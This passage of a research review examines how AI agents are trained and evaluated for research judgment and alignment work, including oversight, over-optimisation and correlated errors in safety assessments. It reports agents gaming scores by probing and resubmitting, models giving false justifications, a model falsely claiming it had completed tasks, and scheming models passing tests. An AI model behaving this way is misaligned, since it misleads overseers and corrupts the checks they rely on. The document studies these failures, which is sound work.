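Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its choices, so they rewarded it for giving a correct answer in a format that included a space for reasoning. One version soon stopped writing reasoning but kept the format. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its verdict.

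Training the model on example explanations first did not reliably solve the problem. Two versions began this way and were then trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. One kept writing coherent reasons. The other's explanations got shorter until it often justified its choices by saying that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions had no dates. Both versions scored 71.4%. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so the training did not reward true reasons. Someone who uses such a model to choose experiments can check how often its predictions come true, but should not treat its explanations as evidence.

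This signal can mistakenly reward a model for spotting the newer method. Wen and colleagues found little sign of this in their system, but nearly all the models that Mule and colleagues trained were more accurate when the newer idea had won, at least on the pairs with the widest gaps. Knowing which idea is newer doesn't help a researcher choose between two new ideas. Mule and colleagues did not test whether their model helps an agent choose what to run.

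### Records of researchers' decisions

Papers mostly leave out the decisions that led nowhere, but the history of a project's code often preserves them. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn these histories into lists of research decisions, such as adding a new comparison or replacing part of a method. They found sufficiently detailed histories for 599 of about 15,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference. These histories contain 13,271 decisions, of which the original researchers kept 76.3% to the end, replaced 12.1% and abandoned 11.5%.

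Gong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict researchers' next decision in a project from their earlier ones. The model first learned to reproduce the researchers' decisions and then received rewards for proposing similar ones. Another model scored each proposal out of 4, with up to two points for changing the same part of the project as the researchers did and up to two for making the same kind of change. The second stage raised the average score from 1.20 to 1.51, so the model's proposals usually still differed from what the researchers did.

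The records were also useful without training. Gong and colleagues had a model summarise 19 project histories as general advice, for example to isolate the cause of a puzzling result in a small problem before changing the method. This advice raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average score at predicting early decisions in other projects from 1.33 to 1.62. The score was 1.33 with advice drawn from finished papers and 1.35 with advice from the same histories in scrambled order. This is good evidence that the order of decisions contains information that papers leave out.

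The model is rewarded for predicting what researchers decided, whether or not the decision was good. Researchers later abandoned nearly a quarter of the recorded decisions, yet the model gets the same reward for predicting those as for predicting the ones they kept. The scoring also ignores specifics, so raising a setting to 16 counts as the same decision as raising it to 32, although choosing the right value may be what takes judgment. Every project in the data led to a paper at a leading conference, so the model sees no examples of projects that researchers should have given up on.

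Gong and colleagues' labels could provide a better reward. A model could learn to predict which decisions a team will later abandon, and warn the next team before that team uses compute on similar ones. The reward would still depend on the researchers' judgment about what to abandon, but that judgment would draw on what they learned after making each decision.

A related approach rewards agreement with a whole field. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trains a model to write proposals that resemble later papers. Graduate students preferred the trained model's proposals to those from prompting alone. The study also compared the model's proposals with ones based on published papers, but all three judges agreed in only 5–12% of those cases. Three people choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would all agree 11% of the time, so this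 comparison cannot show whether the model's proposals are as good as the human ones.

### Rubrics

A grader can also check a research plan against a rubric, which is a list of requirements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read 6,872 machine learning papers and write down, for each one, the researchers' goal and ten things that a good plan for reaching it should include. A model with 30 billion parameters then learned to write plans of up to 750 words from the goal alone, and a frozen copy of the same model graded each plan using the rubric. A plan earned credit for an item only if the relevant part also met seven general standards, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

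Simply training a model to copy good plans did not work. Training a smaller model on summaries of the papers' solutions reduced the share of rubric items it met from 12% to 3%. The model copied the style of the summaries, down to the first word, and began to ignore requirements stated explicitly in the goal.

In the final evaluation, 25 machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote before and after rubric training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They also considered the trained model's plans more thorough, but found them more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in only 44%.

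This is the best evidence from human judges that training can improve research plans, but the experts judged plans that nobody carried out. In 73% of comparisons, they expected the trained model's plan to lead to better results. The studies that evaluated ideas before and after execution found that such expectations are often wrong. A longer list of checks and controls may also impress a reader without improving the main idea.

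Rubrics also include some of the original authors' choices. For example, one goal was to find a way to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. Its rubric required the method to stop revising when successive versions hardly differed, although this wasn't stated in the goal. A plan with another sensible stopping rule could lose credit for that item. This problem affects a minority of rubric items, since the experts considered 84% of them necessary.

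### When the score rises and the work gets worse

The experts' complaints about feasibility are an early sign of over-optimisation, which happens when a model's score from a reward model keeps rising after the real quality of its work has stopped improving. Suppose a grader gives a plan one point for every specific detail. Each of the first ten details helps the reader and makes the plan one point better, but each further detail gets in the way and makes it one point worse. A plan with 10 details is then worth 10 and scores 10, while a plan with 15 is worth 5 and scores 15. Training on this score improves the plans at first and then makes them worse, but the score keeps rising throughout.

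Goel and colleagues observed something similar. The grades that the model's plans received from its frozen copy rose throughout training. Overall grades from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, also rose until about step 120, but then stopped keeping pace. The later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have inflated the frozen copy's grades. On cost and effort, the frozen copy's grades rose while Claude's fell.

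Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. The experts gave that version low ratings for feasibility, so some of the damage had happened before the overall grades diverged. Rubric rewards can thus favour persuasive wording over good planning. In an early version of the training, plans also became much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to mention each rubric item. Goel and colleagues introduced the 750-word limit in response.

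A stronger grader can show when to stop training, but a company training its most capable model has no stronger grader to use. Goel and colleagues say human experts would then have to do the checking.

### Training on alignment proposals

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to train language models with fewer expert judgments. One of their two tasks was alignment research. They collected about 360 project proposals from two training programmes for alignment researchers, the Anthropic Fellows Program and ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. They kept 60 for testing and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment in a given project.

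The "expert" in this study was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that stood in for a human. Ye and Benton first trained Haiku using the expert's own scores as the reward. Haiku's plans improved by 18 points after up to roughly 100,000 gradings. Its answers became repetitive with further training, so Ye and Benton stopped there and treated 18 points as the most Haiku could gain.

They then replaced the expert with a reward model, another copy of Haiku with the same grading instructions. The expert's ratings of the plans rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps, while the Haiku grader's scores kept rising. At the best stopping point, training had recovered 39% of the possible gain, or about 7 points.

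Their remedy is to keep correcting the reward model. Every few hundred steps, the expert grades a new sample of plans and explains its grades, and the reward model trains on these explanations before Haiku's training continues. The samples must be new because Haiku's plans change during training, and a reward model that was accurate on early plans may misjudge later ones. This method recovered the full 18 points with a tenth of the expert gradings. Putting the expert's advice into the reward model's instructions instead recovered about 35%, no better than leaving the reward model unchanged.

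In the other task, writing short stories, a reward model trained only on the expert's scores was easier to exploit than one trained on full explanations. This suggests that researchers who label proposals should record their reasons as well as their preferences.

Even a tenth of 100,000 gradings would take people about 1,700 hours at the ten minutes per proposal that Baig and colleagues allowed for TASTE.

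The study shows that a model can learn to write alignment plans that another model, Opus 4.5, rates highly. The quality of the plans is untested, because no alignment researcher scored them and nobody ran the experiments. A model recovers the full gain by matching whatever Opus 4.5 prefers, including its mistakes. People had already chosen the projects, so the training covered experiment design but not problem selection. Human experts could replace Opus 4.5 as the rater, but a model can also learn to make errors that human reviewers miss.

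No model trained specifically for research taste appears to have a published score on TASTE, the most direct available comparison with alignment researchers' preferences. Tong and colleagues' judge would be the easiest to test, since it already chooses between two short descriptions of research. If it scored no better than its untrained version, that would suggest that learning to prefer highly cited papers is little help in choosing alignment projects. But TASTE has only 92 pairs, so an improvement from 60% to 70% would mean about nine more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

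## Whether taste carries over to alignment questions that cannot be checked

Training research taste requires a standard for judging a model's choices, such as a citation count, a benchmark score or an expert's rating. The central question of alignment research is whether a more capable model will behave well once people rely on it, and no such standard exists for that question until after deployment. A developer who gives the question to agents is betting that judgment learned on checkable problems will carry over to this one.

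### Alignment problems with a score

Agents already do well on alignment problems that come with a score. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 0.23. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that most of the agents' methods were simple and intuitive, but describes one as "alien". That method trains only on the half of the teacher's labels that best fit how the strong model already groups similar examples, and it recovered 0.75 of the gap.

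The agents also showed some experimental taste. When Wen and colleagues made them follow a fixed sequence from proposal to plan to full training run, they did worse than with no prescribed workflow. Left alone, they tested the assumption behind an idea with a cheap experiment and paid for full training only if the assumption held. (This observation comes from development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.)

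The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 is less informative than it first appeared, because Wen and colleagues report no such test of the method that recovered 0.97 of the gap in the small models. Anthropic describes the method it tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78. It raised Sonnet 4's score by half a point, which is within the noise.

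*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covered a broader range of problems, with ten faults that included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and revealing private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. The researchers banned copying answers from a stronger model and disqualified methods that significantly damaged the small model's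 general abilities.

On all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also improved behaviour on almost every fault when tested with Petri, an auditing tool that uses adversarial scenarios to provoke misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year in technical AI safety worked on seven of the faults, each spending up to eight hours developing an idea for one of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favored the agents, because their best method was picked from roughly 150 scored attempts and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

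The experiment closest to the companies' plans used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself, so the 65% does not come from an independent test. The audit also covered only the ten faults that people had already identified.

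### What people contributed

In the weak-to-strong project, people gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. The directions were deliberately vague but still made a difference. A second team of nine agents, given no directions, soon converged on a few ideas and recovered a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. A few words of direction per agent may therefore have improved the result by more than the two researchers did in a week, although this compares only one team with another.

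In the ten-fault project, runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the others. But all the agents began with a survey of the published literature, and they relied on it. In 98% of their methods against flattery, they trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, building on a known technique. When the researchers removed the survey from one run, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. So the agents did not need new advice from experts, but they were using judgment that experts had already published.

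People also chose the benchmarks, which probably took the most taste. For attacks that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, they picked benchmarks covering three kinds of attack, so that a method had to work against all three. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

Someone also had to check that the agents had not cheated to get their scores. In the weak-to-strong project, agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks they found. Tests on new data did not always expose these tricks, because a shortcut such as choosing the most common answer also worked on the new questions. In the ten-fault project, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to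 get a higher score by chance.

Companies divide the work in much the same way. METR assessed four and found no sign of agents setting research agendas. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), by contrast, an agent chose its own questions within a given area and wrote five papers. AI reviewers considered the papers borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. People still had a strong influence on the agenda, since changing the one or two sentences that set the area during development changed the kind of research the agent produced.

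### Deciding when the evidence is enough

An agent can also use a score to decide whether to continue. Without one, it has to judge when an idea has failed or a question has been answered. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking researchers who had worked on those papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it learned from.

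Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate allowance of processor time. The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Execution was not the problem, since the agents resolved all but one of their engineering errors without help. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on such errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

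The agents drew conclusions too early. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent used small or artificial data sets to reject six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, although it had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

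For example, suppose an approach has a 50% chance of working, and a small experiment would detect a working approach only 30% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the approach works falls to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85), which is not a reason to abandon it.

The agents had good warning. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and noticed many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach. (Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally perceptive.)

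*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a similar gap between assessing evidence and acting on it, in a much simpler setting. Agents searched for answers in a source that had stopped being useful, and they recognised the results as useless 97–100% of the time. Yet even after five such judgments in a row, most of the models stopped searching and gave an answer less than 1% of the time. These were small models, and they persisted too long, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up on ideas too soon.

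Claude Opus 4.8 beat researchers' one-shot ideas in the ten-fault project and came close to the expert baseline in TasteVal, with a compute multiplier of 0.84. But when the same model had no score to work towards, it wrote two papers that experts rejected. This suggests that a model can be good at optimising a score without having the judgment needed for open-ended work.

The evidence is limited, though. Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have encouraged the negative result. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures, but stronger models have since appeared.

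### How honest agents could mislead

If agents with these strengths and weaknesses take over alignment research, they may produce safety assessments that look convincing but are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no agent is scheming. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can safely observe how a powerful model behaves when it could do serious harm, so researchers have to study stand-ins.
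2. Judging what the stand-ins imply is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.
3. Agents trained on human approval will make the kinds of mistakes that human reviewers miss.
4. Agents' mistakes are correlated, so more research does not cancel them out.
5. Deployment is the first real test, and an error discovered then may be catastrophic.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second requires human judgment of such evidence to be systematically flawed, which is a stronger claim than that judging it is difficult. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also a fuzzy task, but people do it well and can easily supervise a model that does it. Bowkis and colleagues cite a historical case of flawed judgment, in which 19th-century physicists widely accepted, without evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

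This premise requires errors that researchers share, like the bias against novel proposals that Boudreau and colleagues found in medicine. The low agreement among alignment researchers in TASTE does not establish that they share errors, because the disagreement could come from random errors, which averaging more opinions would fix. Alignment researchers probably do share errors, since they get almost no feedback on their judgments about very capable models, but nobody has measured how large those errors are.

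An example illustrates the third premise. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 mistakes, and reviewers notice 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' verdicts removes 90% of the mistakes they notice and none of the others. The reports now contain 28 mistakes, of which reviewers notice 8. The work has improved, but the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 80% to 29%. Someone who still assumes that reviewers catch 80% of mistakes would conclude that they missed only 2, when they missed 20.

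In this example, training makes the assessment overconfident without adding hidden mistakes. Training could also add hidden mistakes if a persuasive error gets more approval than an admission of uncertainty. Goel and colleagues saw a mild version of this when a model trained on rubrics filled its plans with superfluous detail. Current models also misreport their work in more obvious ways. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

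Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

The fifth premise is why alignment differs from other sciences with unreliable judges. Physicists abandoned the aether because later experiments contradicted it, and the delay harmed nobody, but an alignment researcher who overrates a safety assessment may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

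### Ten papers with one assumption

The premise about correlated errors is the least intuitive because it holds even when every paper is right. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence against scheming in the next model, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

To put numbers on this, suppose a developer initially gives the model a 20% chance of scheming. Each paper reports a different test. A harmless model always passes, and a scheming model passes any one test half the time. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent,

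probability of scheming = (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) = 0.02%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind the tests is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes all of them. If the theory is right, a scheming model passes each test 44% of the time, so its average pass rate on each test is still 50%. Every paper is as accurate as before, but a scheming model now has a 10% chance of passing all ten tests. The probability of scheming is therefore 2.4%, a hundred times higher than before.

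| Tests the model has passed | Chance of scheming if tests are independent | Chance of scheming if tests share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 41 |
| Twenty | 1 in 4.2 million | 1 in 41 |
| Ten, plus one that does not use the theory | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 81 |

Ten more papers of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while one paper on a different basis halves it. A developer with thousands of agents can easily produce the ten similar papers, but it takes taste to recognize that the next paper should have a different basis.

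The example also shows that the difficult judgment is how likely the theory is to be wrong. If that chance is 1%, the answer is about 1 in 370, and if it is 30%, the answer is 1 in 14. No experiment in the ten papers can determine which figure is right.

Copies of one model share their weights, their training data and any bias in the reward model that trained them, which can lead them to make the same errors. Human researchers also share assumptions, but they differ in training and background, and they compete to find fault with one another. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* includes the argument that correlated errors are a more serious obstacle than getting models to pass a bar for research taste on average. If so, a high score on TASTE would offer little reassurance, because a test that scores each choice separately cannot show whether a thousand agents would all make the same mistake.

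### The case for starting with what can be checked

Carlsmith accepts much of this but is more hopeful. He argues that developers only need agents about as good as the best human alignment researchers, which could then help with everything that follows. Recognising good work at that level, on his account, is much easier than evaluating the work of a superintelligence.

At first, those agents would mostly do ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Physicists and biologists also ask fuzzy questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or which interpretation fits best, but they keep correcting their answers as new data come in. Alignment researchers even have some advantages over them, since they can inspect and alter every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of computers.

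Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He considers the human record in fields like philosophy and forecasting the distant future much weaker than in other fields. He proposes using automated experiments to study how to evaluate conceptual research. For example, agents could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data and see whether physicists from other areas can use the model to reach the same results.

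Carlsmith argues that developers may need little new conceptual alignment research to build an AI that can do it, just as they would not need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is responding to the concern that using agents for conceptual work may be circular, since someone has to judge whether their work is good before relying on it.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) addresses a related objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth have both raised and Clymer summarises as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The argument is that people want AI's help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgments would only repeat their bad opinions.

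The objection is strongest if developers reward agents for reaching particular conclusions, and weaker if they reward them for handling evidence well, since people can often judge an argument without knowing the answer. The experts who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues agreed well on which objections succeeded, even in ethics, where they might never agree on the right theory.

Carlsmith also expects commercial incentives to help, because companies that want AI to design drugs or plan a business also have to evaluate fuzzy work and will spend heavily on learning how. But he cautions that the solutions might arrive only after AI systems have become dangerous, and that a flawed safety assessment could do irreversible harm, unlike a failed business plan, which costs money. He also concedes that the safety case for the first automated researchers is partly conceptual, because someone has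 to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues name this as one of two particularly important tasks that are hard to supervise.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) is less optimistic about the near future. Africa, who later graded the persona paper for Kirgis and colleagues, argues that the bottleneck is judgment, both in turning a vague concern into a precise question and in deciding which directions matter. AI can suggest ways to make a concern precise, but people still have to judge whether a suggestion captures what worried them. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months and concluded that senior researchers with good taste would become much more valuable.

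Two later results support this forecast. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". In METR's November tests, researchers considered none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and designing an evaluation largely means making a concern precise. However, the 18 months don't end until September 2027, and experimental taste has improved quickly since March. TasteVal doesn't measure the judgment that Africa describes, so it is unknown whether that judgment is improving at a similar rate.

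### What the dispute turns on

Carlsmith's plan works only if judgment learned on checkable research generalises to research that nobody can check. An agent that does well wherever people can grade it may have learned to find either the right answer or the answer that graders accept. The two skills produce different behaviour only where the graders are wrong, and nobody notices the difference in those cases.

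More success on checkable problems therefore cannot by itself show whether taste carries over to questions that cannot be checked. The evidence on transfer is also mixed, even between fields where every answer can be checked. Tong and colleagues' citation judge, trained only on computer science, improved by 6.5 points in physics. Mule and colleagues trained models to compare methods in language processing, but on other subjects these models did no better than GPT-5 without such training. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in TasteVal, Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell by about half.

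One remedy is to understand generalisation well enough to predict what models will do on tasks that researchers cannot check. Carlsmith suggests testing this in steps. Researchers who can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2, but not level 3, could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on both levels would do well on level 3.

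The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the two steps are. Level 3 may be harder in a way that level 2 was not, for instance because the graders have started to make mistakes. The test also assumes that the model is not deliberately behaving well while researchers can check it.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example closer to alignment. A developer wants an agent that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. Such designs are hard to grade, so the developer trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to grade, and hopes the skill carries over to experiment design. But the quality of those tests limits the training. If some models pass because they recognise the tests as tests, an agent that always predicts "pass" for them would earn full marks without learning anything about honesty.

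Researchers can make this problem easier to study by creating situations where the graders are wrong but someone else knows the truth. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts train an agent on tasks that only experts can judge. If the agent still gives the expert's answer where its trainers would have been fooled, this is direct evidence for the hopeful view that taste carries over. Planted flaws can serve the same purpose, since the examiner knows the answer and the graders don't need to. The main doubt is whether such tasks resemble the real ones, because experts can see a non-expert's errors, while the errors that matter most for alignment may be invisible to everyone.

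The weak-to-strong project is a small version of this experiment, because the student has to learn correct answers from a teacher that is often wrong. The score of 0.97 means a student with a weak teacher did almost as well as one trained on the correct answers.

However, the agents found their methods using a score calculated from the correct answers. A developer facing an uncheckable question has no such score and would have to trust a method that worked elsewhere. This is risky. The agents' second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding worse, and without the correct answers nobody would have known whether it had helped or hurt.

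### Dividing a judgment into smaller ones

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge work they could not judge alone, usually with AI assistance. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to a single point, which a person then decides. Other methods split a large question into parts and combine the answers. If these methods work, developers can reward agents directly for good research and rely less on generalisation. They can also use the methods to check how well a skill has generalised.

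Splitting a question into parts may still leave parts that require difficult judgment. For example, one part of a safety assessment might be to decide how much evaluators can infer about the next agent from an experiment on a model with a planted flaw. Experts could disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier than the whole, but it is an open question whether that holds in alignment. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about very hard subjects. He doesn't expect a large team of untrained people to be able to evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task is divided.

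Combining the parts is a separate problem. Debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows from the last, so that one broken step refutes the conclusion. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, which may depend on one another. In the example of the ten papers, each reviewer could correctly report that a scheming model would pass their paper's test half the time, and multiplying their answers would still give 1 in 4,100 instead of 1 in 41.

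Engineers who assess the safety of other systems partly solve this by drawing a network of how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. The network can include dependencies that someone has noticed, such as two papers that use the same technique, but it cannot include an assumption that every researcher and agent takes for granted.

A developer could also rely on less evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose that agents periodically carry out a few new studies that condense the findings of a large body of research. People could study these closely without having to trust an agent to pick out the most important existing papers. The condensed set would be scored by how accurately another agent, reading only those studies, predicts the conclusions of the original papers. A set built on the same mistaken theory as the originals could get a perfect score, since it would lead to the same conclusions.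 But people can read a few studies more carefully than hundreds, so they would have a better chance of noticing the theory and asking whether it is true.
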